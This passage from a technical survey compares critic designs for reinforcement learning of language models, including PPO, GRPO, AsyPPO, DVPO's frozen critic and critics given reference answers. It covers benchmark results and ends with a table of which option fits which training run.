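With several answers per prompt, S3AC reached 80.5 on batches of 4,096, which was 3.6 points higher than with single answers at the same batch size. One reason may be that the group runs discarded uniform groups, so they generated more answers than they trained on. Dropping groups may lower the score even when a team adds a critic.

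The results are also less clear on small models. With groups of answers, S3AC led by 0.6 points on one 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 on another. With single answers, it beat both critic-free methods on the first model, but on the second it scored 29.8, below the 30.4 of the better critic-free method.

#### T1, SAO and DeepSeek-R1

The GRPO run in *T1* used the same reward, test program and number of devices as the PPO run, but PPO had also benefited from a separate critic warm-up. GRPO solved 46 of 89 tasks (51.7%) at steps 10 and 20, the only checkpoints that the team scored. PPO solved 50 at step 10, and this four-task gap is only slightly larger than the usual variation of about three. PPO barely improved between steps 10 and 60, and its largest later gains came after step 60. Two early checkpoints therefore can't show where GRPO would have finished, although its training reward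 had no upward trend.

Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO, using the same filter on tokens from older policies for both. SAO led by 3.8 to 4.3 points on four mathematics benchmarks and by 2.8 points on software repairs. On AIME 2025, the filter mattered more than the critic. It raised GRPO from 84.2% to 93.5% and prevented a collapse that otherwise came after about 160 steps. Another run scored 94.2%, apparently with the filter and a critic but without SAO's improvements to critic training. Most of SAO's lead on this test therefore seems to require those improvements.

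DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) includes a smaller comparison on mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ but nearly matched it at $\lambda = 1$. This result fits the other evidence on $\lambda$ and suggests that comparisons using PPO's default settings may understate its performance. DeepSeek concluded that GRPO was more practical because it needed less tuning and no second network. But it did not test critic pretraining or a $\lambda$ that adapts to length, and later teams credit these two changes for much of their improvement.

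#### LightningRL

In LightningRL, using a critic lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 80.7%, below the original model's 88.9%. Hu and colleagues suspect that when the model fills in many tokens in one step, the partial answer changes so abruptly that the critic's errors become large enough to flip the sign of many advantages.

The paper describes these errors as accumulating along the answer, but its settings give $\lambda = 1$, where later errors cancel and only the error at the current step remains. That error could still flip the sign of the advantage. The policy had two rewards, one for accuracy and one for speed, and the critic-free method normalised them separately. The paper does not explain how the critic combined them, so a mismatch in scale is another possible cause.

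Each prompt had 32 answers, so the critic could add little by estimating the prompt's difficulty. The result is good evidence against adding an untested critic to a method that already uses large groups, but weak evidence about ordinary language models, which add one token at a time and change the partial answer much less at each step.

### Two small critics

A critic can be much smaller than its policy, as in InstructGPT. Using adapters on a shared base, as in Hydra-PPO, also reduces memory. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested how small a critic can be. On mathematics problems, a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one. For the larger policy, a 4-billion-parameter critic worked, and so did averaging the predictions of two 1.7-billion-parameter critics.

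Averaging helps only if the critics make different mistakes. If each critic's error has variance $v$ and the errors have correlation $c$, the error of the average has variance

$$\frac{v\,(1 + c)}{2}.$$

Two critics with the same pretrained weights and training data make predictions with a correlation close to 1, so averaging them is hardly better than using one. Liu and colleagues therefore trained each critic on a different half of the answers to every prompt. Dividing the prompts between the critics would also have made them different, but each critic would then have had no training on half of the prompts.

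The method, AsyPPO, also uses disagreement between the critics. It leaves the 20% of tokens on which they agree most out of the policy loss, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn there. It also rewards varied choices, except on the 20% of tokens where the critics disagree most. Agreement is an imperfect guide, because two critics with the same origin can make the same mistake.

With two 4-billion-parameter critics, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored about 3 points higher than with GRPO. But in tests on smaller policies, the two changes to the policy's loss raised scores by about 6 and 7 points, so better value estimates may account for little of the gain. AsyPPO's peak memory use was about 20% lower than that of PPO with a full-sized critic. It also shortened each step by about 20 seconds, only 2.5% of the roughly 800 seconds a step took.

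AsyPPO still needs groups, because it divides each prompt's answers between the critics, and it worked best with 32 answers per prompt. It is mainly useful to a team that already samples large groups but lacks the memory for a full-sized critic. In these tests, larger critics kept doing better, but using more than two added little, so the best choice is the largest pair that fits in memory.

### A critic trained once and frozen

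Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, propose training the critic before reinforcement learning and then freezing it. Their method, DVPO, is especially relevant to RLHF because they tested it on human-preference tasks rather than tasks with checkable answers. The frozen critic also replaces the reward model. It learns from scored answers by several models to predict, at each token, the answer's final score. Policy training uses these predictions as advantages.

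The table shows results for two instruction-tuned models. Both tests use a language model as judge, and the AlpacaEval figures correct for answer length.

| Method | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 | 17.1 | 20.6 | 34.4 |
| PPO | 19.4 | 19.6 | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 27.2 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
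| DVPO | 24.7 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 42.6 |

DVPO scored best in every column, and Huang and colleagues report that it used 30% to 40% less memory and 30% to 45% less training time than existing RLHF methods. Its lead almost disappeared when training started from an ordinary supervised Llama 3 8B model, where it scored 11.8 on Arena-Hard and PPO scored 11.7. Neither PPO nor GRPO was consistently better than the other. This comparison is useful because few others use a learned reward model.

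#### Does online training of the critic add information?

The argument for DVPO is that no new human judgements arrive once annotators have finished their work, so the reward model and any critic trained from its scores can contain only the information in the original preferences. Huang and colleagues conclude that a value model trained directly on those preferences is equivalent.

The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because values also depend on what the current policy is likely to write next. Each new batch of answers provides evidence of this, which the preference data cannot do for a policy that does not exist yet.

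Suppose the policy can give either a brief answer with an expected reward of 0.5 or a detailed one with an expected reward of 0.2, because it completes the detailed one well only 20% of the time. A critic frozen at this stage correctly assigns a higher value to the brief answer. If training later raises the success rate of detailed answers to 90%, the detailed answer becomes the better choice, but the frozen critic still pushes the policy away from it. A critic that learns from new answers can correct this as long as the policy sometimes produces a detailed one.

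The formal proof assumes that the frozen critic and the online critic are both within a small error of the current policy's true values, and then shows that they produce similar policy updates. Any two accurate critics would do so. The proof therefore does not show that a frozen critic stays accurate as the policy changes, which is the point in dispute.

As a partial remedy, DVPO also gives its critic sample answers from the policy, which are meant to show what that policy is like. Fresh samples could show that the policy has improved, but a few answers to unrelated questions are a poor guide to whether it can finish answering a particular one. The paper lists as a limitation that the critic does not adapt as the policy evolves.

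On held-out preference data with Llama 3 8B, the frozen critic was 68.1% accurate and PPO's critic was 60.6% accurate. This measures how well each network recognises preferred answers, which is a reward model's task, so it does not show which is the better critic. Testing that would require repeated sampling from the current policy.

A frozen critic also carries the risk that the policy will learn to exploit its mistakes. DVPO observes no reward during policy training, so any systematic mistake in the critic becomes part of the objective, whereas an ordinary critic's mistakes at $\lambda = 1$ add noise around an observed reward. DVPO's good results probably depend on short training that keeps the policy close to the models that supplied the data. A team that trains for longer should periodically score new answers with a separate reward model and retrain the critic when its predictions drift.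 Huang and colleagues also suggest retraining it periodically on newly collected preferences.

### Critics that see the reference answer

A critic does not have to work from the same text as the policy. Venkatraman and colleagues add extra information $z$ to its input, such as the correct answer, and compute the advantage as

$$\hat A_t = R - V(s_t, z).$$

A half-finished Sudoku is much easier to judge with the completed grid. The policy never sees $z$, so it cannot learn to depend on it.

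This leaves the policy's average update unchanged at $\lambda = 1$ if, given the text so far, $z$ does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose. A reference answer meets this condition, and so do other answers to the same prompt with their rewards. A checker's comments on the finished answer do not meet it, because they depend on the tokens that the critic is helping to evaluate. The RLOO baseline is a simple example of such a critic, one that uses only the rewards of the other answers.

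In four experiments with a small model, Venkatraman and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary critic and, in experiments that used groups of answers, with the group average. The critic with extra information did best in all four, and its advantage was largest on Sudoku. When the task was to predict a program's inputs and outputs, this critic received three other answers and their rewards but no solution. It beat the group average, which did slightly better than the ordinary critic.

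The extra input slows the critic, and three additional answers can make that input several times as long. Too much context may also make the critic's estimates less accurate. In RLHF there is usually no correct answer to provide, but a team could give the critic the answer that annotators preferred, the grading instructions, or other answers with their reward-model scores. None of the four experiments used a learned reward model.

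Venkatraman and colleagues call their blend of critic and group average TETHER. It uses the baseline

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho\,V(s_t),$$

where $b_{\text{group}}$ is the average reward of the other answers, and chooses $\rho$ to predict the observed returns as well as possible. An unreliable critic gets a small $\rho$ and does little harm. However, the team pays for both the group and the critic.

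### Critics that reason in text

A critic could also write out its reasoning before giving a value. *Bringing Value Models Back* proposes a generative critic to overcome the limits of a single pass. Venkatraman and colleagues mention reasoning critics only as future work, and suggest that these critics could use tools the policy does not have.

A reasoning critic takes far more compute per prediction than an ordinary critic. An ordinary critic produces a value for every token of an answer in one pass, while a reasoning critic has to generate new text for each value. If it writes 500 tokens at each of ten points in an answer, it adds 5,000 tokens, which is ten times the length of a 500-token chat reply but a quarter of the length of a 20,000-token solution. The design therefore makes more sense for long answers, with values predicted at a few important steps.

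A critic that reasons in text is also harder to train. Gradients from a squared-error loss cannot pass through sampled text, so the critic needs its own reinforcement learning or examples of good reasoning to learn from. This adds a second unstable training process, although the critic is meant to stabilize the first.

### Which option fits which run

The length of the answers, the number of answers per prompt and the available memory matter most.

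| Option | Conditions that favour it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Group baseline (GRPO or RLOO) | Short answers, cheap generation, mixed results within most groups | Wasted groups on very easy or hard prompts |
| Batch average (REINFORCE++) | One answer per prompt, prompts of similar difficulty, short runs | Collapse in long runs |
| Full-sized critic | Long tasks, very uneven answer lengths, one answer per prompt, room for pretraining | A cold critic that slows early learning, as in LiSAO |
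| Two small critics | Large groups already in use, memory too small for a full-sized critic | Shared mistakes |
| Frozen critic | Good preference data, short training that stays close to the initial policy | Outdated values that the policy exploits |
| Critic with extra information | Reference answers or grading instructions, hard intermediate steps | Longer input, and bias if the information depends on the answer's own outcome |
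| Reasoning critic | Long answers with a few decisive steps, ample computing time | High cost and little published evidence |

For training against a reward model, RLOO with four to eight answers per prompt is a sensible starting point. Chat replies are short, so waiting for the slowest one takes little time. A reward model rarely gives every answer in a group the same score, and RLOO doesn't divide by $\sigma$, so it avoids magnifying tiny differences in score. Dropping the critic also saves more memory than dropping the reward model and the reference model together, because the critic is the only one of the three being trained.

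A critic is more attractive in RLHF when conversations have many turns, or when feedback comes from live users who see only one answer. It may also help when the KL penalty varies a lot within an answer because, unlike a single average for the whole answer, a critic can predict the penalties still to come.

A team can test whether a critic is worth using before committing to one. It trains a critic on answers from the current policy, then samples eight answers to each of several hundred new prompts. For each answer, it computes $R - V(s_t)$ at several points and $R - b_{\text{group}}$ once, where $R$ is the reward-model score without KL penalties, the same quantity the critic was trained to predict. If the critic's errors do not have clearly lower variance than the group baseline's, the critic is not yet worth using. Knowledge of the prompt alone would reduce the variance by about an eighth,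 whether rewards are binary (0 or 1) or continuous. A much larger reduction shows that the critic has learned something about the answer itself.
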